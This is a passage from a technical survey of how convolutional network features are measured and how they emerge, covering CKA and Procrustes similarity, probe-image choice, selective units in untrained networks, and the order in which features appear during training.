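$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert Y-XQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the singular values. If both tables first have their norm scaled to 1, the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. For the channels that swapped roles it is 0, because *Q* may also exchange columns, so this measure misses the swap too. For the eleven components it is 2 − 2√(10/20) ≈ 0.59, a much clearer signal than the drop in CKA from 1 to 0.95. On BERT, the Procrustes distance registered the change after about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy had fallen to 70%, which is still late.

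The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted neurons from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked the resulting changes in the networks' behaviour better than canonical correlation did.

A more serious objection for studies of fine-tuning is that a few images can determine the CKA score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical copies of a layer's activations and derived the value CKA approaches as a single image is moved further away in one copy. With 10,000 images, activations that vary equally along 100 directions and a moved image of average strength, their formula gives about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 images haven't moved. The shift has no effect on the next layer's output if that layer's weights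 are orthogonal to it.

Their theorem also applies when a whole class of images moves away from the others. CKA falls, even though the same boundary can still separate the classes with the same margin. Fine-tuning trains the late layers to separate classes, so a low CKA there could come partly from classes moving apart rather than from new features. Davari and colleagues also adjusted networks to make CKA high or low as they chose, while barely changing the networks' outputs.

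CKA also causes a problem in comparisons across three stages because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, a point Davari and colleagues credit to Williams and colleagues (2021). A pretrained layer can have a CKA of 0.71 with both its random initialisation and its fine-tuned version, while those two have a CKA of 0 with each other. If 1 − CKA is used as the distance, the distances from the pretrained layer to the other two add up to 0.58, but the distance between those two is 1. Converting the scores to angles solves this, since the two 45° angles add up to the 90° between the random and fine-tuned layers.

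CKA is still among the most widely used measures, according to *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). *POUR* (2025) uses CKA to study how networks unlearn, and defends it on the grounds that similarities between images are far more stable across random initialisations than the activations of individual units. The paper also shows that slightly stretching some directions more than others changes the score only a little. This addresses concerns about training noise, but not the objection about outliers.

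Other researchers have changed the measure. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of images that are near neighbours in both layers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses only the order of the distances between images, so the number of outliers limits how much they can affect the result. The choice of measure can change the conclusion even without outliers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two layers can pass a test based on nearest neighbours but fail one based on CKA, because the distances can be in the same order in both layers and still differ in size.

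In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas abandoned CKA because of these criticisms. They fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks on three target datasets. After each pass through the training images, they compared the feature maps of individual filters with those of the pretrained network, using the Procrustes distance and a shape metric, which is the angle between two sets of activations after a step that partly evens out their variances. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, such a wide spread means that the measures disagreed badly in some cases.

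### Distance between weights

The ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance compares the filters directly and needs no images:

$$d_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j,c}\big(w_k^{\text{after}}(i,j,c)-w_k^{\text{before}}(i,j,c)\big)^2}$$

The distance between weights before and after training can also be computed over all the filters of a layer at once. Gonthier and colleagues averaged such distances over layers and got 1.26 for their main fine-tuning experiment on paintings. This value means little without a reference, because the distance grows with the number of weights. If every weight changes by 0.01, a filter with 576 weights moves by 0.24 and one with 1,296 weights by 0.36. Dividing the distance by the norm of the original weights makes layers easier to compare.

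A large distance between the weights before and after training doesn't prove that the network computes anything new. Doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles its activations, but halving the next layer's weights on those activations restores the original output. Weight distance also misses changes in a channel's response that come from earlier layers. It is therefore best used to measure how far training moved the weights, alongside measures of what the channels respond to.

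### The choice of probe images

Every other measure requires running a set of images, called probe images, through both networks. These can come from ImageNet, the target domain or a third source such as Broden, and the choice can affect the result.

If a network fine-tuned on greyscale X-rays has a channel that measures the difference between red and green, that channel gives the same value on every X-ray. Subtracting the mean leaves a column of zeros, so the channel contributes nothing to CKA. Even if its response to colour had changed completely, CKA on X-rays could still be 1. On ImageNet photographs, the same change would lower the score.

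The overlap ratio can also overstate how much a channel has changed. A channel that detects dogs' snouts responds only weakly and accidentally to X-rays, so a slight change in the weights could replace most of its top 100 X-rays while its top 100 photographs of dogs stayed the same. Target images show how the network's response to the new domain has changed, and ImageNet images show how much of its old behaviour survives. Gonthier and colleagues used paintings for both the overlap ratio and CKA, so their scores don't show how the fine-tuned network would respond to photographs.

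Kornblith and colleagues tried both options on two close domains. They compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, using the test images of each as probes. With either set of probes, the early layers of the two groups were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks. The choice of probes didn't change this result for small photographs, but it might for X-rays and ImageNet, which are much further apart.

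CKA also depends on the number of probe images. If two layers of 288 channels contained only independent noise, their expected CKA would be roughly 288 / (*n* + 288), where *n* is the number of images. That is 0.74 with 100 images and 0.03 with 10,000. A small medical dataset can therefore make unrelated layers look similar, unless the researcher uses an unbiased version of CKA that corrects for this. For larger samples, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 ImageNet images for all the pairs of models tested.

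### Matching channels between separately trained networks

To find a channel's closest counterpart in a separately trained network, a researcher can run the same images through both networks and correlate each channel's activations in one with those of every channel in the other. For two sets of 288 filters, this gives 82,944 correlations. According to Kornblith and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2015) then chose the set of pairs with the highest total correlation.

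When channels are matched by correlation, the result depends on whether two channels can share a partner. Suppose channel A in the first network has correlations of 0.9 with P and 0.8 with Q in the second, while channel B has correlations of 0.7 with P and 0.1 with Q. If each partner can be used only once, pairing A with Q and B with P gives the highest total correlation (1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing), even though A correlates more strongly with P. If partners can be shared, A and B are both matched with P.

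This method gives every channel a partner, even if it has no real counterpart, so the strength of the correlation matters. With 100 probe images and 288 candidates, the best correlation would be close to 0.3 even if all activations were independent noise. Matching single channels also fails if one network uses three channels for what the other does with one. Wang and colleagues (2018) therefore looked for groups of channels that can reproduce each other through weighted sums. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the largest matching groups that Wang's team found in intermediate layers were very small.

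### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it compares | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap ratio | One channel's top images at two stages | A change in which images activate the channel most | What the images have in common, and changes outside the top set |
| Class entropy | The class labels of a channel's top images | Concentration on a few classes | Which classes they are, and patterns that cut across classes |
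| Network Dissection | A channel's strongest regions and labelled concepts | A switch from one named concept to another | Concepts outside the vocabulary |
| Linear CKA | Similarities between images in two layers | Large changes in how a layer arranges the images | Swapped or rotated channels, and changes in directions of low variance; a few outliers can dominate the score |
| Procrustes distance | Two layers after the best rotation | Large changes, and more of the smaller ones than CKA | Swapped or rotated channels |
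| Weight distance | The filters themselves | How far training moved the weights | Changes inherited from earlier layers, and whether the network's output changed |
| Matching by correlation | Single channels of separately trained networks | Channels that respond to the same images | Features spread over several channels |

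## What do channels respond to before any training?

An untrained channel also has a preferred image, because random weights define a function just as trained weights do. At a single position in the first layer, the preferred patch is a scaled copy of the filter, which before training is a small square of random colours. For deeper layers, researchers find the preferred image by activation maximisation, as they do in trained networks.

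Baradad, Wulff and colleagues made a large collection of such pictures in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021). They applied the 2017 recipe to single units, or pairs of units, near the output of a ResNet-50 with random weights. They chose late units because shallower layers gave pictures that looked less like images. The pictures have oversaturated colours and lack both very dark and very bright areas. Their energy decreases with spatial frequency at a rate typical of photographs.

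Baradad and colleagues tested whether such pictures could replace photographs as training data, and their results give a rough measure of how much structure the pictures contain. They trained a version of AlexNet on 105,000 of them without labels, rewarding similar outputs for two crops of the same picture and different outputs for crops of different pictures. A simple classifier trained on the resulting features correctly labelled 35% of the test images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 21% with features from an untrained network, 31% with features learned from noise with a photograph-like spectrum, and 60% with features learned from ImageNet photographs.

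The pictures of random units therefore contain slightly more usable structure than noise with the right spectrum. Part of that structure probably comes from the method used to make the pictures, since it favours low spatial frequencies and uses colour axes measured on photographs. Pictures from a ResNet-50 trained on images of overlapping random shapes raised the accuracy only to 39%.

Gonthier and colleagues published optimised images for several channels of an untrained InceptionV1, along with the 100 paintings that activated each channel most, and set them beside the equivalent images and paintings for the same channels after training on paintings. Even a channel that detects nothing in particular has a top 100, because the program only ranks the paintings. A motif shared across a trained channel's top 100 is therefore evidence of learning only if the same channel's top 100 lacked that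 motif before training.

### Why random filters prefer waves

For one simple kind of unit, the best input can be derived mathematically instead of found by search. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a unit that applies one filter at every position of a region, squares the responses and adds them up. They proved that this unit's best input is a wave, whatever the filter's weights.

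The proof is easiest to follow on a line of *n* positions whose ends join to form a ring, so that the filter wraps around (circular convolution). If *x* is the input and *f* the filter, the responses are *r* = *f* ∗ *x* and the output is

$$p(x)=\sum_{m}r_m^2$$

Let *X*(*v*) be the strength of the wave with frequency *v* in the input's Fourier transform. Convolution multiplies each wave by a fixed number *F*(*v*), the filter's response at that frequency. The total energy is the same whether one adds it up over positions or over waves, which gives

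$$p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_v |F(v)|^2\,|X(v)|^2,\qquad \sum_m x_m^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_v |X(v)|^2=1$$

The second equation fixes the energy of the input at 1. The output is then a weighted average of the squared frequency responses |*F*(*v*)|², and the input decides only the weights. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best input puts all its energy into the filter's strongest frequency *v*\*:

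$$x_m\propto\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi v^{*}m}{n}+\varphi\Big)$$

The phase φ does not appear in the output, so shifting the wave along the ring does not change the score. The same argument applies to images, where each wave has a vertical and a horizontal frequency. If the filter's strongest frequency is zero, the best input is a uniform patch.

Take the filter [1, −1] on four positions, which subtracts from each value its neighbour's. Its squared frequency responses are

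$$|F(v)|^2=\big|1-e^{-2\pi i v/4}\big|^2=2-2\cos\frac{\pi v}{2}$$

or 0, 2, 4 and 2 for *v* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The strongest frequency is *v* = 2, the wave that changes sign at every step. Four inputs of equal energy confirm this:

| Input | Values | Sum of squared responses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 |
| Single dot | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Two halves | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 2 |
| Alternating | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 4 |

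The input with two halves contains the kind of edge one would expect this filter to detect, but it scores only half as much as the alternating input. Without the squaring, positive and negative responses would cancel, and the sum would be zero for every input.

A filter with weights 0.9, 0.4 and −1.1, which have no obvious pattern, gives the same kind of result. Its squared frequency responses on four positions are 0.04, 4.16, 0.36 and 4.16. The two equal maxima belong to one wave that repeats every four positions. Any input of the form (*a*, *b*, −*a*, −*b*) with energy 1 scores 4.16, wherever in the wave it starts.

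Filters in real networks don't wrap around, but Saxe and colleagues proved that for a *k* × *k* filter on an *n* × *n* region, some wave still scores within 4*k*³‖*f*‖²/*n* of the best possible score. No input can score more than *k*²‖*f*‖², so this guarantee is useful only when the region is more than four times as wide as the filter. The theorem also covers only a single layer with squaring, whereas the networks in most visualisation studies use rectification and several layers. It is a reason to expect stripes and other repeating patterns from random early channels, and strong contrast at a particular scale in their top paintings, but it doesn't predict what a late channel will show.

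Saxe and colleagues suggested that this built-in preference helps explain why random networks classify images surprisingly well. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 53.2% for their best random network, 59.5% for their best trained one and 28.2% for a classifier that used raw pixels. They then gave every position its own random filter, which removes the convolution that the theorem depends on. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and by 3.8 on photographs of toys, so most of the advantage over raw pixels must have another source.

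These networks had one layer of filters, and their trained versions were fine-tuned only briefly. Random weights do much worse in a deep network on a harder task. Baradad and colleagues found that a classifier using the features of a randomly initialised ResNet-50 labelled 4.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 67.5% when the network had first been trained on ImageNet without labels.

### Which invariances come from training?

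Because the phase in the theorem is free, the unit is invariant to shifts, meaning its output stays the same when the pattern moves. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found that units in a random VGG-19 were much less invariant than those in a trained one, which seems at first to contradict this.

They looked at one position of each channel, and searched for a whole batch of images that all activate it strongly while differing from one another as much as possible. The search maximises

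$$\sum_i a(x_i)+\alpha\sum_i\log P(x_i)+\lambda\min_{i\ne j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is the activation for each image *x*<sub>i</sub>, and the second favours images that are natural according to a separate model. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, which Cadena and colleagues measured in the activations of the preceding layer. They raised λ for as long as the average activation stayed above 90% of its maximum. If the images can become very different while the activation stays that high, the unit is insensitive to the differences between them.

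In conv3_1, the first layer of VGG-19's third block, the smallest distance grew at least twofold for all 256 channels and up to a hundredfold for some. All of these channels were more invariant than the units of the random network. One trained unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Another responded to circular shapes of various sizes and colours, but only in the lower half of its receptive field.

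The comparison is imperfect because the distances are measured in the preceding layer, which is random in one network and trained in the other. Cadena and colleagues scaled both distances to 1 at λ = 0, but they may still grow at different rates as the images diverge. The gap appears in every channel of the layer, so the choice of distance is unlikely to explain all of it.

The two results are consistent because they concern different outputs. Saxe and colleagues summed responses over a whole region, and that sum hardly changes when a pattern moves. In the example with [1, −1], shifting the alternating input by one place leaves the total at 4, but the response at each position switches between 1 and −1. A single unit in conv3_1 has only two 2 × 2 pooling layers beneath it, which absorb shifts of a few pixels in a receptive field 24 pixels wide. The unit can respond to grid lines regardless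 of their position and direction across that whole field, or of the background colour, only if its weights are suitable, and random weights rarely are.

Architecture also affects which invariances a network learns. Cadena and colleagues found far less phase invariance in ResNet-50 than in the corresponding layers of VGG-19, although both networks were trained on the same task.

A channel's average activation across an image changes little when a pattern shifts position, whatever the channel's weights. So a repeating pattern in an image optimised to maximise that average is not evidence that the channel learned to ignore position.

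### Face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) reported a much more specific preference in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They drew AlexNet's convolutional weights at random 100 times and showed each network greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each. They matched the categories in brightness, contrast, size and position, and placed every object on a scrambled background.

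Baek and colleagues counted each position of each channel as a separate unit, so the fifth convolutional layer has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to the other categories, with *P* < 0.001 in a rank-sum test. On average, 250 units in the fifth layer met this criterion, or 0.58%. The share was 0.008% in the first layer, 0.05% in the second, 0.49% in the third and 0.53% in the fourth.

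The face-selective units were spread across the channels rather than forming a face channel. Units at different positions in the same channel differed in selectivity, even though they share a filter. A fifth-layer unit receives input from a window 163 pixels wide in a 227-pixel-wide image, so each position covers a different part of a centred face. There is therefore no reason to expect an image optimised for a whole channel to show a face.

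Baek and colleagues instead made a preferred image for each single unit, in two ways. In the first, they presented 2,500 images of blurred bright and dark spots and summed them, weighting each image by the unit's response to it. They repeated this 100 times, adding new spots to the latest result each time. In the second, a search algorithm adjusted the input code of an image generator. Both methods produced face-like patterns for the face-selective units and, for example, flower-like patterns for units that preferred flowers.

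The spots are the better evidence because the generator had been trained on ImageNet, which includes photographs of people. Even with the spots, the measure of resemblance is partly circular. Baek and colleagues correlated each picture with the same 200 faces they had used to select the units, and a unit chosen for its response to those faces is likely to have a preferred image that resembles their average.

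Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, but random variation between images can't account for 250 face-selective units. If no unit distinguished faces from anything else, about 22 of the 43,264 would still pass a test for responding more to faces than to one other category, and fewer would pass against all five.

That hypothesis is easy to reject, though, because a random unit computes a fixed function of the pixels, and the average face differs from the average chair, so almost any unit will respond slightly more to one than the other. With 200 images per category, small differences become statistically significant, and among tens of thousands of units some will favour each category. Among the units for which Baek and colleagues made preferred images, 772 were selective for horns, 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands.

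They also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39 of them. Classes whose images formed a tighter cluster in the fifth layer's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). They concluded that faces may not be special, and that objects with a simple, consistent configuration are more likely to have selective units.

Several controls make simpler explanations less likely. The units responded less to scrambled faces and to images that kept only the local texture of a face, so they weren't reacting to an eye or a patch of skin. They responded more to four sets of new faces than to other objects, and less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. The number of these units barely changed when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value.

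These results could still reflect a preference for the coarse layout of light and dark that centred faces share. Scrambling a face destroys this layout too, turning it upside down moves the light and dark areas, and new faces have much the same layout as old ones. Matching two categories for overall brightness and contrast doesn't control for where the light and dark areas lie. A stricter test would use blurred patterns with the layout of a face but without eyes or a mouth.

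The paper's title also refers to detection. Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to separate faces from other objects using the responses of 465 face-selective units, and it did almost as well as one that used all 43,264 units. The network's weights were untrained, but the detector depended on training the classifier and on the 1,200 labelled images used earlier to choose the face-selective units.

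In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), from the same laboratory, rendered nine kinds of object from different angles. They again found selective units in randomly initialised versions of AlexNet, and more units were selective for toilets than for any other object. In the fifth layer, each network had on average 96 toilet-selective units that counted as invariant to viewpoint and 504 that preferred one view. A unit counted as invariant if a test found no significant difference between its responses to five views, so a unit with very variable responses could pass. Even at face value, the result doesn't conflict with that of Cadena and colleagues, who compared all the channels of a layer, while Cheon and colleagues searched a much larger number of units for a few unusual ones.

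When Baek and colleagues trained the networks on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no class for them, the number of face-selective units fell, and those that remained were less selective than the ones in the untrained networks. When they added faces as an extra class, the number also fell, but selectivity rose above the untrained level.

### Reconstructing images with random weights

Some visualisation methods start from a real image, and here random weights can do as well as trained ones or better. He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, ran a photograph through a VGG-19 with random weights and recorded the activations of one layer. Then they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced the same activations:

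$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert F^{l}(x)-F^{l}(x_0)\rVert^2$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the photograph and *F*<sup>l</sup> gives the activations of layer *l*. They could recover the photograph from any of the 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the last pooling layer holds only a sixth as many numbers as the image itself. With the trained VGG-19, reconstructions from that layer seldom showed even the outlines.

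He, Wang and Hopcroft built the random network in their main experiments layer by layer, drawing several sets of random weights for each layer and keeping the set that best reconstructed a photograph of a monkey. This selection seems to matter little for the comparison, since purely random weights also gave a lower reconstruction error than the trained network in the one example they report.

A plausible reason is that training on classification teaches a network to discard detail that doesn't help it tell classes apart, such as the exact position and shade of every hair when distinguishing a monkey from a flamingo. Random filters mix details together without selectively removing any. A poor reconstruction from a late layer would then be a sign of learning, while a sharp one would show how much detail the architecture preserves.

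Texture synthesis uses a different target. Instead of matching the activations themselves, the optimiser matches how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same places:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_{k}F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

where *F*<sub>ik</sub> is the activation of channel *i* at position *k*. Adding up over positions discards the arrangement of the image and keeps its texture. With random weights, He, Wang and Hopcroft produced textures that they considered almost indistinguishable from the originals. The trained network did slightly better on textures with a neat, regular arrangement. They also redrew photographs in the style of well-known paintings, with results comparable to those from a trained network, though with slightly rougher lines.

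An earlier attempt at texture synthesis with a random VGG produced only noise, which suggested that trained filters were crucial. He, Wang and Hopcroft think it failed because the layers were poorly balanced. They scaled each layer's contribution by its effect on the pixels, so that no layer dominated the synthesis. A random network may therefore fail to produce a good picture because of its settings, and a fair control needs as much tuning as the trained network received.

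They argue that a visualisation that works equally well on an untrained network explains the architecture and not the training. This applies most clearly to reconstruction and texture synthesis, where a real image supplies the content and the network only has to preserve it. A sharp reconstruction of a painting from a fine-tuned network, for example, would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about paintings. Activation maximisation has no source image, so a recognisable arch or eye must come from the weights, the search procedure or an image generator.

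## What does training on ImageNet add, and in what order?

Some image activates an untrained channel most strongly, but a person could seldom name what it shows. After ImageNet training, people can say what many of the channels respond to. Among these, the early channels respond to edges and colours, deeper ones to textures and curves, and the deepest to wheels, dog heads and whole objects.

### From edges to dog heads

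InceptionV1 has three ordinary convolutional layers before its nine modules. Most channels in the first layer are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its border, and it responds to edges that run in one direction. A colour-contrast detector responds where a colour meets its near opposite, such as blue next to yellow.

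Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, and the second layer combines them. For example, the dark-to-bright edge filter with −1, 0, 1 in each row has a bright-to-dark counterpart with 1, 0, −1. A second-layer channel that adds their activations responds to an edge regardless of which side is dark. In the third layer, about a quarter of the channels detect a single longer line, and others detect tiny curves, corners or a spot of one colour surrounded by another.

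The first two modules, mixed3a and mixed3b, contain less obvious features. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) suggests that these channels help find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background. In mixed3b, a family of channels detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each channel responding to a different orientation.

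Evidence beyond optimised images also supports calling these channels curve detectors. They respond to artificial curves at the expected angle and only weakly to straight lines. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph that activated one of them, its response faded and the next channel in the family responded instead. The weights connecting an earlier, smaller curve detector to a later one are positive along the path of the curve, so the later channel adds up short pieces that lie along it. Olah and colleagues then set such weights by hand and largely reproduced the behaviour of the original channels.

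Channels for parts and objects appear in the middle of the network. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many channels for dogs. Over three layers, some respond to heads that face left and others to heads that face right, and each group inhibits the other. A later channel combines the two groups and responds to heads facing either way. In mixed4c, one channel detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Channel 9 of mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball.

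Many channels respond to more than one kind of pattern. In the module after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Channel 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Early layers have mixed channels too. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies a sparse autoencoder to channel 44 of the second layer, which earlier researchers could not categorise, and splits it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. If a mixed channel's response to one pattern grows during fine-tuning, the channel may seem to have learned something new, even though it already responded to that pattern.

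Other architectures show a similar progression. In their modified AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh and text in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5. Zhou and colleagues counted the AlexNet channels for which people could agree on a description:

| Type of description | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
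|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All described channels | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

The object descriptions in layer 2 may be inaccurate, because a channel with a small receptive field may respond to a texture or colour that usually comes with an object, and its field is too small to cover the whole object. Automatic labels can be inaccurate in the same way. Network Dissection matches channel 372 of InceptionV1's mixed3b most closely with cats, but the channel seems to detect whiskers that point left.

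### Why first layers end up alike

Researchers have long noticed that different networks learn similar first-layer filters. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the similarity with an energy profile. They took small patches from the training images and calculated their principal components, *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on. In photographs these are roughly waves, and the broad ones account for most of the variation. The profile records how strongly the layer's *K* filters respond to each component:

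$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k\cdot u_i)^2$$

For two-pixel patches, the components are (1, 1)/√2, which measures overall brightness, and (1, −1)/√2, which measures the difference between the two pixels. The filter (1, −1) has energy 0 on the first component and 2 on the second. On average, filters with random weights have the same energy on both components, so their profile is flat.

Trained networks have a profile that peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low for very broad and very fine waves. Chowers and Weiss trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the CelebA faces. On each dataset, the profiles of networks with different random initialisations correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and changing the number of first-layer filters made almost no difference. The correlation between VGG-11 and ResNet-18 was lower, at 0.80 to 0.92, and the correlation between trained and random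 filters was close to zero. Networks trained on ImageNet had a similar profile to the other trained networks.

The measure ignores any rotation of the filters, so two layers can have the same profile without sharing any filters. It shows that the weight given to each frequency is similar across networks.

Two experiments by Chowers and Weiss count against the idea that this agreement arises because intermediate frequencies are the most useful for recognising objects. That idea is plausible because very fine waves are often noise and very broad ones often reflect the lighting. But when they froze the first layer at its random weights, deep VGG networks did about as well on CIFAR-10 as when they trained every layer. And when they trained networks on random labels, which no feature can predict in general, the profiles still had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the true labels.

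Their own explanation starts from a simplified network with one layer of filters and no rectification. Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the typical strength of component *i* in the image patches, *c*<sub>i</sub> its covariance with the labels and η the learning rate. Each training step changes the average filter's weight on that component, *v*<sub>i</sub>, as follows:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-\eta(\lambda_i^2v_i-c_i)$$

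If *v*<sub>i</sub> starts near zero, after *t* steps it is

$$v_i=\frac{c_i}{\lambda_i^2}\Big(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\Big)$$

Single components of small patches have almost no correlation with the class of the image, so *c*<sub>i</sub> comes mainly from chance, and its typical size is proportional to λ<sub>i</sub>. Substituting this gives the energy profile, apart from a constant factor and a small contribution from the initial weights:

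$$e_i\propto\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

The labels have dropped out. Only the statistics of the patches, the learning rate and the number of steps remain. For three components with λ² of 100, 10 and 1, and a learning rate of 0.005, the formula gives:

| Component | After 1 step | After 20 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (λ² = 100) | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Intermediate (λ² = 10) | 0.016 | 0.203 | 0.316 |
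| Fine (λ² = 1) | 0.005 | 0.095 | 1.000 |

At first the filters favour the broad waves, because these are the strongest in the images. With unlimited training, they would favour the fine waves by exactly enough to make all waves equally strong in the output, an effect called whitening. Training stops before that point, when the filters most favour waves of intermediate width.

Chowers and Weiss fitted this formula to real networks by adjusting the number of steps. The correlation was 0.90 on average for five ImageNet networks and 0.96 for networks trained on CelebA. They also tested labels that depend on a component, sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes according to their energy in the fifteenth component. The resulting profile did not resemble the one from random labels.

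Similar first-layer filters are weak evidence that two networks learned from similar objects. Small patches of faces and of everyday photographs, for example, have similar statistics, which is enough to produce similar filter profiles.

### The order of emergence

Zeiler and Fergus tracked how features changed during training. At eight points between epochs 1 and 64 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), they projected the strongest activation of randomly chosen channels back to the pixels. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They judged this by eye from one training run, in which they lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stalled, so a different learning-rate schedule could change the timing.

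Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to measure when detectors emerged, but in an AlexNet trained on Places205 rather than ImageNet. Places205 contains 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene classes, such as kinds of room or landscape. Object and part detectors began to appear in the fifth layer after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one epoch. One channel detected snowy mountains earlier, at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through that epoch.

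This is much earlier than the 40 to 50 epochs that Zeiler and Fergus report for upper layers, but the two results are compatible. A channel counts as a detector as soon as its overlap with a labelled concept passes a low threshold, and it can keep changing long after that. Two channels that Zhou and colleagues followed first detected roads and later cars and airplanes. Both objects often appear on tarmac, so the channels may have started by detecting the surface and then narrowed to the objects on it.

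Features progress from edges to objects across layers, but a single channel does not seem to follow the same order during training. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that channels in the fifth layer detect textures or materials before they come to detect objects or parts.

Smaller datasets may stop this development early. In *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017) trained VGG-16 from random weights on only four ImageNet classes: tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers. By epoch 4, the images optimised to activate the four outputs showed green lines, pink shapes, a coloured horizontal line and brown shapes. Accuracy later reached 93%, but the images never resembled the objects. For a VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes, the images showed frog eyes, flamingo necks, pool balls and hamburger buns.

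Punjabi and Katsaggelos conclude that a network learns features only as complex as its task requires. This is plausible, since colour is a strong cue for telling a flamingo from a hamburger. But the small network also trained on only 4,800 images for 23 epochs. That is about 110,000 images counting repeats, less than a tenth of one epoch on ImageNet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an easy task from that of too little training.

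In recent work, the largest changes come early in training. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) examines how images cluster in the layers of ResNet-152. Before training, more than 85% of the images fell into clusters of over 1,000 images, and the last layers had far fewer clusters than after training. The sharpest changes came in the first few of 90 epochs. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) follows channels in networks trained on CIFAR-100. In an untrained ResNet-18, channels that scored high on a local measure of information also tended to carry more information about the class label, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Within about ten epochs the correlation fell to 0.39, as training began to separate channels that are informative in general from those that help with the task.

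Evidence that early layers settle first is mixed, at least in vision transformers. *IRIS* (2026) finds that they do in a large transformer trained on images and captions. The model's earlier layers respond most selectively to edge orientation and become so very early in training, while later layers gradually lose selectivity. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, used sparse autoencoders to find features at every layer and at successive points in training. They found that deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. Features also moved between layers, mostly early in training and more often towards the input.

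The two studies measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Järve and colleagues looked only at the classification token, a slot where the transformer collects a summary of the image. Edge detectors in the early layers could settle in the slots for the image patches without leaving much trace in the classification token. A convolutional network has no such token, so the result is not strong evidence against the order that Zeiler and Fergus saw.

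### What differs from one training run to the next

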